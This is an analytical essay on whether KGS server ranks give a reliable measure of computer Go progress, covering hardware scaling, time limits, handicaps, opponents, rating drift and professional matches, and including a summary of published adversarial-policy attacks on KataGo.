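At 70 points per Fuego stone, the same total gain is between five and six and a half stones, more than twice the difference that KGS displayed. A stone measured between programs therefore can't be used as a KGS rank in a progress series.

Pachi gained about two ranks from roughly eight doublings, or a quarter of a rank each. This is below 0.43 mainly because most of the doublings came from adding machines to a cluster. Coulom put the best programs about five stones behind professionals and did not expect a Crazy Stone one million times faster to close the gap. A factor of one million is about 20 doublings, so his view implies that each would add less than a quarter of a stone on average.

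A forum member in the thread with topazg gave another example, The Many Faces of Go. It was supposed to be 1 dan on an ordinary two-core computer, and its KGS account was 2 dan on a machine about six times as powerful. Six times is 2.6 doublings, which predicts a gain of 1.1 ranks, close to the one-rank difference. But topazg asked whether the 1 dan figure was a KGS rank, and nobody in the thread knew.

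These values apply to Monte Carlo programs without neural networks. Programs with neural networks, which learn from game records or self-play to judge positions and suggest moves, gained more from extra computing. Laskos, in *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, played Crazy Stone Deep Learning at ten seconds a move against itself at five. The slower setting won 58 of 80 games on a phone and 56 of 80 on a PC, which he converted to 168 and 147 Elo points. The samples are small, and self-play probably inflates the gain. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a study of a program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, still found about 200 points per doubling for its final version. A correction based on Pachi would therefore probably be too small for the strongest bots of 2016 and 2017.

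### Did hardware account for half the progress?

Grace found that the gains from faster hardware were "consistent with accounting for around half of all progress" in Go. If programs improved by one rank a year, hardware would have to contribute about half a rank of that. According to *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, a page on computer-go.info, processor power doubles every two years. At 0.43 ranks per doubling, faster hardware would add only 0.22 ranks a year.

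The answer depends on both conversion figures:

| Elo per doubling | Elo per rank | Ranks per year from one doubling every two years | Doublings per year needed for half a rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 0.22 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 150 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 230 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

Even in the most favourable case, ordinary improvement in processors is not enough, and operators must also have moved to larger machines. In the first case, four years of progress would require 4.6 doublings, or about 24 times as much computing. Faster processors would supply a factor of four, and operators would have to get the remaining factor of six by using more processors.

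That is possible, because the machines in Wedd's reports varied widely. Zen19 ran on eight cores at 2.26 GHz in May 2012. By early 2016, according to posts in yoyoma's thread, Zen19X had 24 cores at 3.1 GHz. The number of cores times their speed had grown by a factor of 4.1. That is two doublings, or nearly 0.9 ranks at the higher rate. Zen's best account gained one rank between March 2012 and January 2016, so larger hardware might explain most of that gain. However, the account that reached 6 dan in 2012 was Zen19D, and its machine may have been faster than Zen19's.

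*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses much broader data, comparing the strength of Go programs, estimated from games against people, with the computing power each program used. That power had grown by 95% a year since 1990, or almost one doubling. At 0.43 ranks per doubling, this growth would add 0.41 ranks a year, close to the half that Grace proposed. But the data include the enormous machines of the AlphaGo period, so the computing power of a typical KGS bot probably grew more slowly.

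They also found that a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 246 Elo points, and that differences in computing explained 49% of the variation in strength across 104 observations. The 49% measures how closely the programs lie to a straight line on a chart of strength against computing, so it does not confirm Grace's half. Their figures for the trend would give hardware a much larger share of the improvement. Computing power grew by a factor of 10^0.29 a year, which at 246 points per factor of ten corresponds to 71 points a year, or 85% of the average annual improvement of 84 points. The two figures cover somewhat different periods, because the 84-point average includes programs from the 1970s and 1980s.

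Neither percentage separates the effect of hardware from that of algorithms. Later programs had both faster computers and better methods, so a comparison across decades attributes to computing some of the improvement that came from better methods. Thompson and colleagues acknowledged that their figure for computing implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. They based their causal argument on experiments by practitioners in each field. The Pachi tests are experiments of this kind because only the number of playouts changed.

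Their Elo scale also differs from the one KGS implies. They converted ranks to points with the European Go Federation's scale, which normally places amateur ranks 100 points apart. At that spacing, 246 points is about 2.5 ranks, or 0.74 ranks per doubling. The controlled tests with Pachi gave at most 0.43, and improved algorithms could easily account for the difference.

An equal split is least plausible for the years before Monte Carlo programs. According to the computer-go.info page, extra processor power did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006 because they could not use it effectively. Grace's evidence on doublings comes entirely from Monte Carlo programs, so it can't support her estimate for all three decades. For the Zen19 series from 2009 to 2013, hardware probably contributed between a fifth and a half of the progress. A contribution of half would require much larger machines,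 and the surviving records don't show whether Zen19's everyday machine grew that quickly.

### Thinking time and Zen's accounts

A program can also get more playouts by thinking longer. Doubling the time per move has much the same effect as doubling the cores in one computer, but it also gives the human opponent more time. A program's rank therefore rises at slower time settings only if the program benefits more from the extra time than its opponents do.

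Zen played at several settings under different names. According to a post in yoyoma's thread, Zen19D had no main time and nine overtime periods of 15 seconds. A player who moves within 15 seconds keeps the period, so Zen19D's opponents had to play nearly the whole game at that speed. Zen19S allowed 20 minutes of main time, followed by five periods of 30 seconds. Zen19D reached 5 dan in June 2011 and Zen19S in January 2012.

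Zen was then improving by about 1.3 ranks a year, so seven months corresponds to roughly three-quarters of a rank. Another forum member, hyperpape, estimated that the fast bots were ahead by "a stone's difference or so" and considered medium-slow bots the most accurate measure. The two estimates agree fairly well, although neither comes from a controlled test. The accounts may have run on different machines, and the delay in KGS ratings could have shifted either date.

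The difference probably arose because short time limits weaken people more than programs. Most of a Monte Carlo program's strength comes from the first seconds of its search, and halving the time weakens it by perhaps 50 to 100 Elo points. A person with 15 seconds may have no time to check a long sequence or count the score, and one bad mistake can lose the game. In the same thread, speedchase called nine periods of 15 seconds the ideal timing for computer Go and doubted that Zen had reached 6 dan.

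If Zen gained 0.4 ranks from twice as much thinking time but still ended up three-quarters of a rank lower, its opponents must have gained more than a full rank. This is only an illustration, because nobody measured the two settings with the same version of Zen on the same machine. But it shows why Pachi's results alone can't be used to correct for a change in time limits, since they cover only how much the program gains.

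The KGS formula does not adjust for time limits, so a 5 dan account at fast settings and one at slow settings look the same on a chart. Zen19N was the hardest account to interpret. In March 2012, yoyoma reported that it was at 5 dan, one rank below Zen19D, but it had both slower hardware and slower time settings, so how much each affected its rank cannot be determined.

### Correcting a progress series

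The cleanest way to isolate software improvement is to run every version of a program on the same machine with the same time per move. Playing 400 games between two evenly matched versions is enough to measure their difference to within about 35 Elo points at 95% confidence. The opponents should also include programs of a different type, so that self-play does not inflate the gains. However, this method does not produce KGS ranks, and it requires working copies of the old versions, which may be hard to get for commercial programs such as Zen.

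The choice of machine also affects the outcome, because programmers tune each version for a certain number of playouts. In Baudiš and Gailly's tests, disabling a rule that favours moves near the previous one weakened Pachi by 66 Elo points at about 5,000 playouts per move and by 121 at 250,000. A version from 2009 might therefore look weaker against its rivals on modern hardware than on the computers of 2009. Running the comparison at both a low and a high number of playouts would reveal this.

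Large numbers of playouts quickly become impractical to test. Baudiš and Gailly stopped at 8 million because the next step would have required 5,000 games of more than nine hours each, which would take over five years on a single machine.

For KGS ranks, the simplest precaution is to follow one account at one time setting and start a new line on the chart whenever its hardware changes. An account can keep its name on new hardware, so the operator's statements and the tournament reports are worth checking.

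Where the hardware is known but different, an error band is more honest than a single corrected figure. For machines of the same type, the correction is

log₂(C₁ / C₂) × g / 230

where C₁ and C₂ are the computing power of the two machines and g is the Elo gain per doubling, from 50 to 100. Adjusting a rank earned on 16 cores to a four-core standard would lower it by between 0.43 and 0.87. For a larger cluster of similar machines, g should be nearer 40. If the gains are smaller against people, as Coulom believed, even the lower correction may be too large.

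The machine a program normally ran on is often unknown. If it could have had anywhere from 4 to 16 cores, hardware alone adds up to 0.87 ranks of uncertainty to a 2 dan rating, on top of rounding and luck. This matters little when measuring ten years of progress, but it is nearly as large as the gain that a one-year comparison is meant to detect.

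## Checking who the opponents were and how they played

Even on a fixed machine at a fixed time setting, a program's rank depends on the people who play it. The account Zen19X reached 7 dan in January 2016. After the announcement in yoyoma's thread, Uberdude, a British 4 dan, looked through its games. The vast majority were against low-dan players who took moderate handicaps. Only one was an even game against a 7 dan. Zen19X won it by killing a large group in the centre, and Uberdude thought the opponent had underestimated the program's skill at this.

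One such win is weak evidence. With k = 1.3, a bot in the middle of 6 dan would beat a player in the middle of 7 dan in 21% of even games, and a bot in the middle of 5 dan would do so in 7%. Uberdude wanted to see more even games before confidently calling Zen19X a 7 dan. He explained that such games were rare because KGS had hardly any 7 dans, and when one was online, a weaker player would probably accept the bot's offer first. Many people like to play stronger opponents, and KGS puts a tilde beside the rank of those who rarely play anyone weaker than themselves. A strong bot that accepts all challengers will therefore play mostly handicap games, whatever its operator intends.

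### How handicap games can shift a rank

When a bot gives n stones, the KGS formula subtracts n ranks from its rating. This is correct only if a stone is worth exactly one rank at every level. If a stone is really worth s ranks, the bot's rating settles too high by

n(1 − s)

A bot with a true rating of 6.7 might give four stones in every game. If each stone is worth only 0.8 ranks, the server overestimates the handicap by 0.8 ranks, so the bot's rating settles at 7.5 and the account shows 7 dan instead of 6 dan. If each stone is worth 1.2 ranks, the rating settles at 5.9 and the account shows 5 dan. Playing more games does not correct the rating, because the error is repeated in every game.

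DeepMind's 2016 tournament between programs gives a rough idea of how large s might be, but doesn't show whether it is above or below 1. A free move there was worth 153 to 199 Elo points. At the usual 230 points per rank, that is 0.67 to 0.87 ranks, so a bot that always gave four stones would look 0.5 to 1.3 ranks too strong. But a rank in the same tournament was worth only about 150 points. At that rate, a free move is worth 1.0 to 1.3 ranks, and the bot would look up to 1.3 ranks too weak.

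Giving a handicap may also hurt a program more than it hurts a person. A Monte Carlo program that starts four stones behind loses most of its playouts, so its counts may barely separate good moves from bad ones. This would lower its rating. Comparing a bot's results at different handicaps would test for this effect.

### Zen19X against stronger players

By 31 January, Zen19X had beaten two 6 dans, two 7 dans and two 8 dans. One of the 8 dan accounts belonged to Pavol Lisý, a European professional. Uberdude now found 7 dan "more believable".

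The formula supports him. It gives a bot in the middle of 7 dan a 1.8% chance of winning all six games, and a bot in the middle of 6 dan only a 0.018% chance, assuming that all six opponents were in the middle of their grades and that the two games against 8 dans had no komi. If Zen19X lost no other games to such players, the results favour 7 dan by about 100 to 1. Uberdude listed only wins, so there may have been losses too, but each loss to a 7 dan would reduce these odds by only about a third, and five would still leave them at about 10 to 1.

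Another player objected that the game against Lisý had no komi, which gave Zen some handicap. The KGS formula allows half a rank for missing komi, so the result is valid for rating purposes, but it does not show that Zen19X was as strong as Lisý.

In the forum discussion *KGS Ranking adjustment?* (2020), a player called jann estimated that about one in three games between players of nearly equal rank has no clear winner, because the result depends on whether they chose to use komi. Another member, xela, answered that this causes no problem for a rating system, which only has to compare each result with the one it predicted under the agreed conditions. That is right as long as half a rank is the correct allowance. But jann's estimate is a good reason to give the komi with any "beat an 8 dan" entry in a progress series.

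### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Bill Spight, an experienced player in the same thread, called a rating system "a fool's errand" because no single number can represent a player's strength. Skill at Go combines several abilities, such as reading ahead, invading, using influence, memory and emotional control. It is therefore possible that player A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. No three ratings can reproduce this, because A's would have to be higher than B's, B's than C's, and C's than A's.

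Suppose each of these three wins 70% of its even games against the player it usually beats. If all three pairs play equally often, the KGS formula gives everyone the same rating and predicts a 50% chance of winning every game, when the true chance is always 70% or 30%. Suppose also that A is a bot, and that B and C have equal ratings from their other games. The bot's rating settles 0.65 ranks above theirs if it plays only B and 0.65 ranks below if it plays only C, a difference of 1.3 ranks with the same program, machine and time setting.

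Spight thought that such cycles were not unusual among three amateur 1 dans but would be almost impossible between a 1 dan, a 1 kyu and a 2 kyu. He had never heard of a 2 kyu who regularly beat a 1 dan in even games. He concluded that ratings contain an uncertainty that further games cannot remove, and that whole ranks reflect reality better than precise ratings. This is sensible advice for comparing two bots, because a difference of half a rank may come entirely from their opponents.

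His reasoning about distant ranks depends on human players' skills being fairly balanced. A person who reaches 1 dan has usually met most common kinds of fight many times, and opponents have punished the worst mistakes. Programs can be much less balanced. MoGo held 1 kyu on KGS as CzechBot but could misplay a finished capturing race that beginners understand. A program also tends to repeat its mistakes until its author changes it, so anyone who finds a weakness can use it again.

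### Regular opponents and casual games

In the 1990s, people who knew a program's weaknesses could beat it at much larger handicaps. It is not known how much regular opponents lowered bots' ranks on KGS, but the formula suggests that one person would have little effect on a busy account. Suppose a bot's opponents all have the same rating, and it wins half of its even games against everyone except one regular, who beats it nine times out of ten. If the regular plays 10% of the bot's games, the bot's rating falls by 0.12 ranks. If the regular plays half of them, it falls by 0.65. The server would also raise the regular's rating, which would make the effect smaller.

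Casual play would have the opposite effect. People may try strange openings against a bot, or play while tired, because there is no human opponent who would mind. If they play half a rank below their normal level, the bot's rating will be half a rank too high. This effect is plausible, but its size is unknown.

Sandbaggers, who deliberately keep their rank below their real strength, can push a bot's rating either way. They raise it by losing to the bot on purpose and lower it by later beating the bot from a rank that is too low. KGS forbids sandbagging and may remove the rank of a player who forfeits too many ranked games while ahead. The effect of sandbagging on bots is undocumented, although KGS's policy documents the practice itself.

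### Escapes, time losses and disconnections

Opponents who escape, or leave without resigning, can deprive a bot of wins. If a fraction x of the bot's wins never reaches the record, its rating changes by about

ln(1 − x) / k

If a dan-level bot lost one win in five to escapes, its rating would drop by 0.17 ranks. A weaker bot, with k = 0.85, would drop by about 0.26. The server's rules show that escapes happen, but the one-in-five rate is only an illustration. The effect on a rank is probably smaller than many operators expect.

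Losses on time and disconnections lower a bot's rating more, because they replace a win with a loss. If technical faults turned a tenth of its wins into losses, a bot that should score 50% would score 45%, and its rating would fall by 0.15 ranks. Wedd's tournament reports document many such faults, and the GnuGo2 forfeits show that they also happened in ranked games. Excluding games lost to these faults is reasonable when measuring how well a program plays Go, but a loss on time may still be a fair result, for example if the program managed its time badly in a difficult position.

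### A top-ranked bot with a beginner's weakness

All of these effects are modest. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) give the strongest evidence that a bot can hold a very high rank and still have a gross weakness, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo is a free program by David Wu that combines a neural network with tree search.

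The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's internal values. It began against early versions of KataGo without search and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough.

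The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers blocked this with an extra rule about passing and trained another adversary, which exploited a different weakness. This adversary let KataGo surround a small group with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounded the ring and captured it, though a person who had played for a few months might have saved the stones. KataGo usually put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

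Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (KataGo's measure of search, roughly comparable to playouts). Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo at this setting was much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on good home hardware.

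The adversary was bad at ordinary Go. The researchers put it on KGS as Adversary0 for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and held a rank of about 17 kyu, or −16 on the number line. Under the KGS formula, a 17 kyu would have less than one chance in a billion of winning an even game against a 9 dan. Yet the adversary could beat KataGo, KataGo could beat any amateur in normal play, and many amateurs could beat the adversary. Spight considered such a cycle almost impossible between distant ranks.

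One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games without computer help against JBXKata005, the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. JBXKata005 ran a custom version of KataGo and had no connection with the researchers. Fifteen games is a small sample, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for Pelrine's win rate is still about 68%. From these results alone, the KGS formula would place Pelrine two ranks above the bot.

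Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. According to Wang and colleagues, a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. KGS would not have counted the nine-stone game toward a rating, because its limit is six stones.

These results show that a program can win thousands of games against ordinary opponents without revealing a weakness like KataGo's. They do not show that Zen or Crazy Stone had the same weakness on KGS before 2016. Those programs worked differently from KataGo, which learned by playing against itself.

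### Have defences removed the weakness?

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

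The two kinds of extra training gave KataGo good protection against earlier attacks. The vision transformer, however, still lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original ring adversary, which had never trained against it. None of the three defences withstood newly trained attackers:

| Version attacked | Visits per move | Best attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
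| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used rings of different shapes. The researchers found a separate weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo searched further.

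In an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved, because there are too many variations to cover by adding examples. The weakness has become harder to exploit, but there is no good reason to assume it is gone.

The vision transformer has the clearest link to KGS ranks. Tseng and colleagues ran it there for 1,000 ranked games, and its rating peaked at 10.98, ninth among all accounts on the server. Most of the games were against people, who usually took one to six handicap stones. Since strong professionals rarely play on KGS, the researchers concluded only that the bot was much stronger than many strong amateurs. Pelrine then beat the bot at the same settings with a ring attack, the easiest of the attacks Pelrine reproduced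 by hand.

Ordinary opening knowledge could also change a result. Ryan Li, a 4 dan professional, beat the vision transformer with a complicated corner sequence called the Flying Dagger, which the program played badly. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in the next game, and the program won.

### Does such a weakness make the rank wrong?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes the attack as evidence about strength in general. On this view, a program that people can reliably beat is not stronger than people.

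A KGS rating predicts only how an account will do against opponents like those it has already played, and few of those opponents know how to set up a ring attack. The vision transformer's 1,000 games are good evidence of how it would do in its next hundred against similar people. Pelrine's win does not contradict that, so the rating remains useful for its original purpose.

However, the prediction depends on what opponents know, which can change after someone publishes an attack. Other people have used ring attacks to beat several programs. Even so, these attacks may barely change a rating. If a bot generally wins half its games, and one opponent in twenty beats it as reliably as Pelrine beat JBXKata005, its rating falls by only 0.07 ranks, which is too little to see on a chart of whole ranks. A rank in a progress series is therefore good evidence of a program's typical results on KGS, but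 poor evidence that its play has no serious gaps.

### Checks in a game archive

An account's game archive lists each game's opponent, handicap, type and result. After removing free and tournament games, a reader can use the archive to judge how far to trust the account's rank.

**Even games.** The saved game files record handicap and komi, so a reader can count the games played with no handicap stones and full komi. The reader can then use the KGS formula to estimate one rating from these games and another from the handicap games. With 40 even games and 160 handicap games, all between well-matched opponents, chance alone can make the two estimates differ by about half a rank. A larger gap suggests that the handicap stones were not worth one rank each, in which case the even games are the better guide.

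The number of distinct opponents can be misleading if one person played many of the games. A better measure is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each opponent's share of the games. If one regular played 50 of 100 games and 50 other people played one each, the sum is 0.5² + 50 × 0.01² = 0.255. The result is equivalent to about four equally active opponents, not 51. Removing the most frequent opponent and estimating the rating again shows how much the rank depends on that person.

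This check counts how many opponents were at or above the bot's own rank when they played, and looks at how the bot did against them. The day after Zen19X's promotion, Uberdude found only one even game it had played against a 7 dan. A rank supported by so few games against opponents at that level deserves a note in the series until there are more.

Each game's result shows whether the bot lost by resignation, on points, on time or by forfeit. Estimating the rating with and without the time losses and forfeits shows how much they affect it, and checking the final positions shows whether the bot was losing anyway. The final positions of unfinished games also need checking, because some may be wins that the bot never received. If one opponent has beaten the bot repeatedly, replaying those games together may show large groups dying in the same way each time, which is a sign that the opponent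 has found a weakness.

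## Comparing the ranks with matches, other rating lists and forecasts

Checking whether KGS ranks as a whole were right requires results from outside the server's rating system, because a game archive can reveal problems only with individual accounts. Nick Wedd's list of human–computer matches on computer-go.info runs from the 1980s to 2017 and gives the players, handicaps, results and often the hardware.

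### Turning a match into a rank

Wedd also plotted the matches on graphs. A game appears in *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* if it meets these conditions:

- Wedd knew of the game and listed it.
- A leading program played it.
- The human player had a known rating.
- It took place on the 19×19 board.
- It had a known handicap of fewer than 18 stones.

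To put the games on one scale, he assumed that a handicap stone is worth one amateur grade at every level and that a professional grade is worth a third of a stone. A professional 1 dan counts as an amateur 6⅓ dan, and a professional 9 dan as an amateur 9 dan. He valued a handicap of n stones at n − ½, half a stone less than KGS does. A program should therefore have an even chance against a professional of grade g if its own rating is

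6⅓ + (g − 1)/3 − (n − ½)

For a 9 dan professional who gives four stones, the break-even rating is 9 − 3½ = 5.5.

In November 1997, three Taiwanese inseis (trainee professionals) each gave HandTalk eleven stones. Wedd treated them as amateur 6 dans and put their strength, adjusted for the handicap, at 6 kyu, or −5. His half-stone rule would have given −4.5, but the one-stone margin he allowed on each side covers the difference. HandTalk won two of the games, and for each he drew a black ribbon from 7 kyu down to the bottom of the graph, marking those strengths as slightly improbable because they were too low. For the game it lost, he drew a white ribbon from 5 kyu upwards. The ribbons are partly transparent, so they darken where several results agree, and the program's strength probably lies between the black and the white.

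Wedd warned that the programs ran on hardware ranging from a two-core laptop to AlphaGo's 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs (graphics processors, which run neural networks quickly). He also treated ranks from different countries and servers as equal, although they differ considerably. A "leading" program may have been a grade or so weaker than the best of its day.

Practice against a program could matter more than any of these. In July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, then a 5 kyu, gave HandTalk 17 stones and won. That result puts the program at about 21 kyu or lower by Wedd's conversion, while the inseis' games eight months earlier had put it near 6 kyu. Gailly had spent many games learning its weaknesses, and he played the commercial version, which may have been weaker. Wedd thought practice was less of a problem from 2008, because Monte Carlo programs play partly at random and an opponent can't rely on a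 particular blunder.

### The Ing challenges

The 1997 match was part of a series that ended before KGS bots existed. The Ing Foundation of Taiwan held an annual computer tournament from 1985 to 2000, and the winner could play young human opponents for a further prize. A program that won two games out of three at 17 stones earned 100,000 Taiwanese dollars, and the next prizes were for winning at 15, 13, 11 and 9 stones. The final prize, for winning an even match, was 40 million.

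| Year | Program | Opponents | Handicap | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5 dans | 17 | 3 of 3 |
| 1991 | Goliath | Three young 5 dans | 15 | 0 of 3 |
| 1993 | HandTalk | Three 12-year-old 3 dans | 15 | 1 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 15 | 2 of 3 |
| 1995 | HandTalk | Youth champions aged 9 and 10 | 13 | 2 of 3 |
| 1996 | HandTalk | Three young players | 11 | 0 of 3 |
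| 1997 | HandTalk | Three inseis | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| 1998–2000 | Three different programs | Three inseis each year | 9 | 0 of 9 |

Grace described this as progress of a bit under a stone per year, but jumpy. Some of the jumpiness comes from the two-stone steps between handicaps, since a program that had improved by one stone could not win at a new handicap. The rate also depends on the end date. The winning handicap fell by six stones between 1991 and 1997, or one stone a year, but nobody had won at nine stones by 2000, which lowers the average for 1991 to 2000 to 0.67 stones a year.

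The opponents changed too. A 5 dan who gives 17 stones and a 3 dan who gives 15 both test a program at −11.5, between 12 kyu and 13 kyu, so Goliath's win in 1991 and HandTalk's defeat in 1993 are consistent with no change in program strength. A rise from −11.5 in 1991 to −4.5 in 1997 would be 1.2 ranks a year, but the grades of 12-year-olds from different years are probably not comparable enough to justify that precision. The Ing results support the claim that programs gained roughly one stone a year in the 1990s, a period for which KGS has no data.

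### Professionals against the bots of 2008 to 2017

In August 2008 MoGo, running on an 800-node supercomputer, beat the 8 dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap, which has a break-even rating of 0.2. On 17 March 2012 Zen, running on four PCs with 22 cores in total, played the 9 dan professional Masaki Takemiya. It won with five stones and then with four, at break-even ratings of 4.5 and 5.5. From MoGo's win to Zen's four-stone win, the break-even rating rose by 5.3 ranks in 3.6 years, or about 1.5 a year. KGS bots were improving at a similar pace at the time, from low dan ranks in 2009 to 6 dan three days before the Takemiya match.

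One win is weak evidence of a program's exact strength. Under the KGS formula, a bot rated 4.5 would have had an 11% chance of winning both Takemiya games, and a bot rated 6.5 about a 73% chance. The result is therefore about seven times as likely for a 6 dan bot as for a 4 dan bot, but it barely distinguishes 6 dan from higher ranks.

The Densei-sen, a yearly event in Tokyo from 2013 to 2017, provides a longer test. According to *Densei matches*, the top two programs from a computer tournament each played a professional, with 30 minutes of main time and then 30 seconds per move, except in the second game of 2017, which was slower.

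| Date | Professional | Handicap | Break-even rating | Result | Best KGS rank reached by a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 | Crazy Stone won, Zen lost | 6 dan |
| March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 | Crazy Stone won, Zen lost | 6 dan |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 4 | 5.5 | DolBaram won | 6 dan |
| March 2015 | Cho Chikun, 9 dan | 3 | 6.5 | Crazy Stone lost | 6 dan |
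| March 2016 | Koichi Kobayashi, 9 dan | 3 | 6.5 | Zen won, DarkForest lost | 7 dan |
| March 2017 | Ryo Ichiriki, 7 dan | None | 8.3 | FineArt and DeepZenGo won | 8 dan (August 2016) |

For the six games from 2013 to 2015, the rating that best fits the results is 5.6, with a 95% range from about 4.4 to 6.9. This agrees with the leading programs' KGS ranks, which were 5 or 6 dan depending on the account. The organisers may have considered KGS ranks when setting the handicaps, but they did not control the results. The matches also support the slowdown in the KGS record. Programs had beaten a 9 dan professional with four stones in March 2012, and they still needed four stones to do so three years later.

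These estimates all depend on Wedd's value for a 9 dan professional. If such players are one stone stronger than he assumed, every break-even rating in the table rises by one, and the programs of 2013 to 2015 would be rated 6.6. The conversion is too uncertain to tell a 5 dan from a 6 dan, but an error of this kind would not change the estimated rate of progress.

Zen's four-stone win over the 8 dan professional Atsushi Ida on 7 February 2016 is much less informative, because a bot in the middle of 7 dan should win such a game about 95% of the time. Zen used the same type of server as Zen19X, which had reached 7 dan on KGS ten days earlier. In the thread started by yoyoma, Uberdude had expected four stones to be too many, and he found the game dull because Zen made concessions and still won. Zen faced a harder test six weeks later, when it beat Kobayashi at three stones.

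In even games against amateurs, there is no handicap to adjust for and no professional rank to convert. In 2015 Zen lost 3–1 to Franz-Josef Dickhut, a 6 dan, and 2–0 to Rita Pocsai, a 5 dan, and beat István Rigó, a 3 dan. The rank that best fits these results is about 4.9 dan, with a 95% range from 3.4 to 6.5. This is slightly below the 6 dan rank of Zen's best KGS account at the time. The players had European ranks, which KGS does not try to match. Dickhut and Pocsai also had an hour each plus overtime, which would be expected to lower the estimate because slower games favour people. A year later, with neural networks in use, Zen beat another European 6 dan, Lukas Krämer, by 3–1.

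### Rating drift on a server without people

Programs also played on CGOS, the Computer Go Server, which pairs them automatically and gives them Elo ratings. No people play there, so its ratings cannot be read as human ranks. But a program could play hundreds of games under fixed conditions, so CGOS should be better than KGS for measuring small improvements.

CGOS ratings can drift a lot over several years. Coulom (2021), in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, reported that a new version of Crazy Stone had a lower rating than the version he had connected three years earlier, even though it won almost every game against that older version.

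Coulom first suspected that strong programs were losing on time to weak ones. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the program Aya and maintained CGOS, suggested that games between copies of the same program with different numbers of playouts might also be a cause. Of the 731,369 games in all, he first left out the 10,247 lost on time and recalculated the ratings, then did so again without 128,873 games between related programs as well. The old Crazy Stone stayed ahead in both lists, so neither cause was enough to explain its lead.

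The discussion continued under Yamashita (2021), in *CGOS source on github*. Coulom reconnected a version with the same neural network and hardware as the old one, whose strength should have been almost identical:

| Version | Network | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyStone-18.04 | Old, as rated three years earlier | 4,065 |
| CrazyStone-57-TiV | Old, reconnected in 2021 | 3,618 |
| CrazyStone-81b-TiV | New | 4,032 |

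The same network had lost about 450 points, or roughly two KGS ranks at 230 points each. In the 2021 ratings, the new network was 414 points ahead of the old one, which is sensible, so only the comparison across three years had failed.

Coulom now suggested that the disappearance of the older Monte Carlo programs was responsible. They had easily beaten GNU Go and lost easily to the neural-network programs. Without them, a neural-network program's rating depended directly on its games against GNU Go and could not rise as high. Yamashita thought that the server's history had split into the eras of Zen, Leela Zero and KataGo, with few games between programs from different eras. He had seen a similar effect in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The leading woman professional, Ichiyo Shimizu, had a rating of 1,578, but only 1,286 if he left out her games against other women.

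David Wu, KataGo's author, pointed to the openings. Perhaps 30% of the games between some pairs of programs entered the Flying Dagger corner sequence, and one program would repeatedly fall into the same trap. Some strong programs also misjudged ladders, which are chases across the board whose outcomes depend on distant stones. Crazy Stone, running only 15 playouts a move, beat a strong Leela Zero network twice with nearly the same ladder.

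Yamashita tried treating the old and reconnected versions as one program, but the other old ratings hardly changed. Coulom concluded that the Elo model was too wrong for these games and that there was no easy fix.

KGS had better protection against this kind of drift, because thousands of regular players connected one generation of bots to the next and the anchors held the scale in place. As a rough check, the GNU Go account gnugo3pt8 appears at 6 kyu on one tournament list and at 7 kyu in 2016. Two readings can't rule out drift, but they suggest that any drift was well under two ranks. The proper test is Coulom's method. Anyone with an old program and the machine it ran on could reconnect it to KGS and see whether it regains its old rank.

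### Forecasts built on KGS ranks

In June 2011, when Zen had just reached 5 dan, a player in *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. The 2012 blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* traced Zen19's rise from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 and found "no principled reason" to expect the improvement to stop.

In yoyoma's poll of March 2012, most voters expected a bot to reach a consistent 7 dan on KGS within two years. One chose within six months, ten within a year, eleven within two years and two within three. Two expected it to take more than five years, and one promised to quit Go before it happened. Nobody chose three to five years, the correct answer. yoyoma wondered where the doubters had gone, and hyperpape thought that even two years would be a major slowdown. Another player said that it depended on another breakthrough.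 He was probably right, because Zen19X reportedly reached 7 dan thanks to neural networks.

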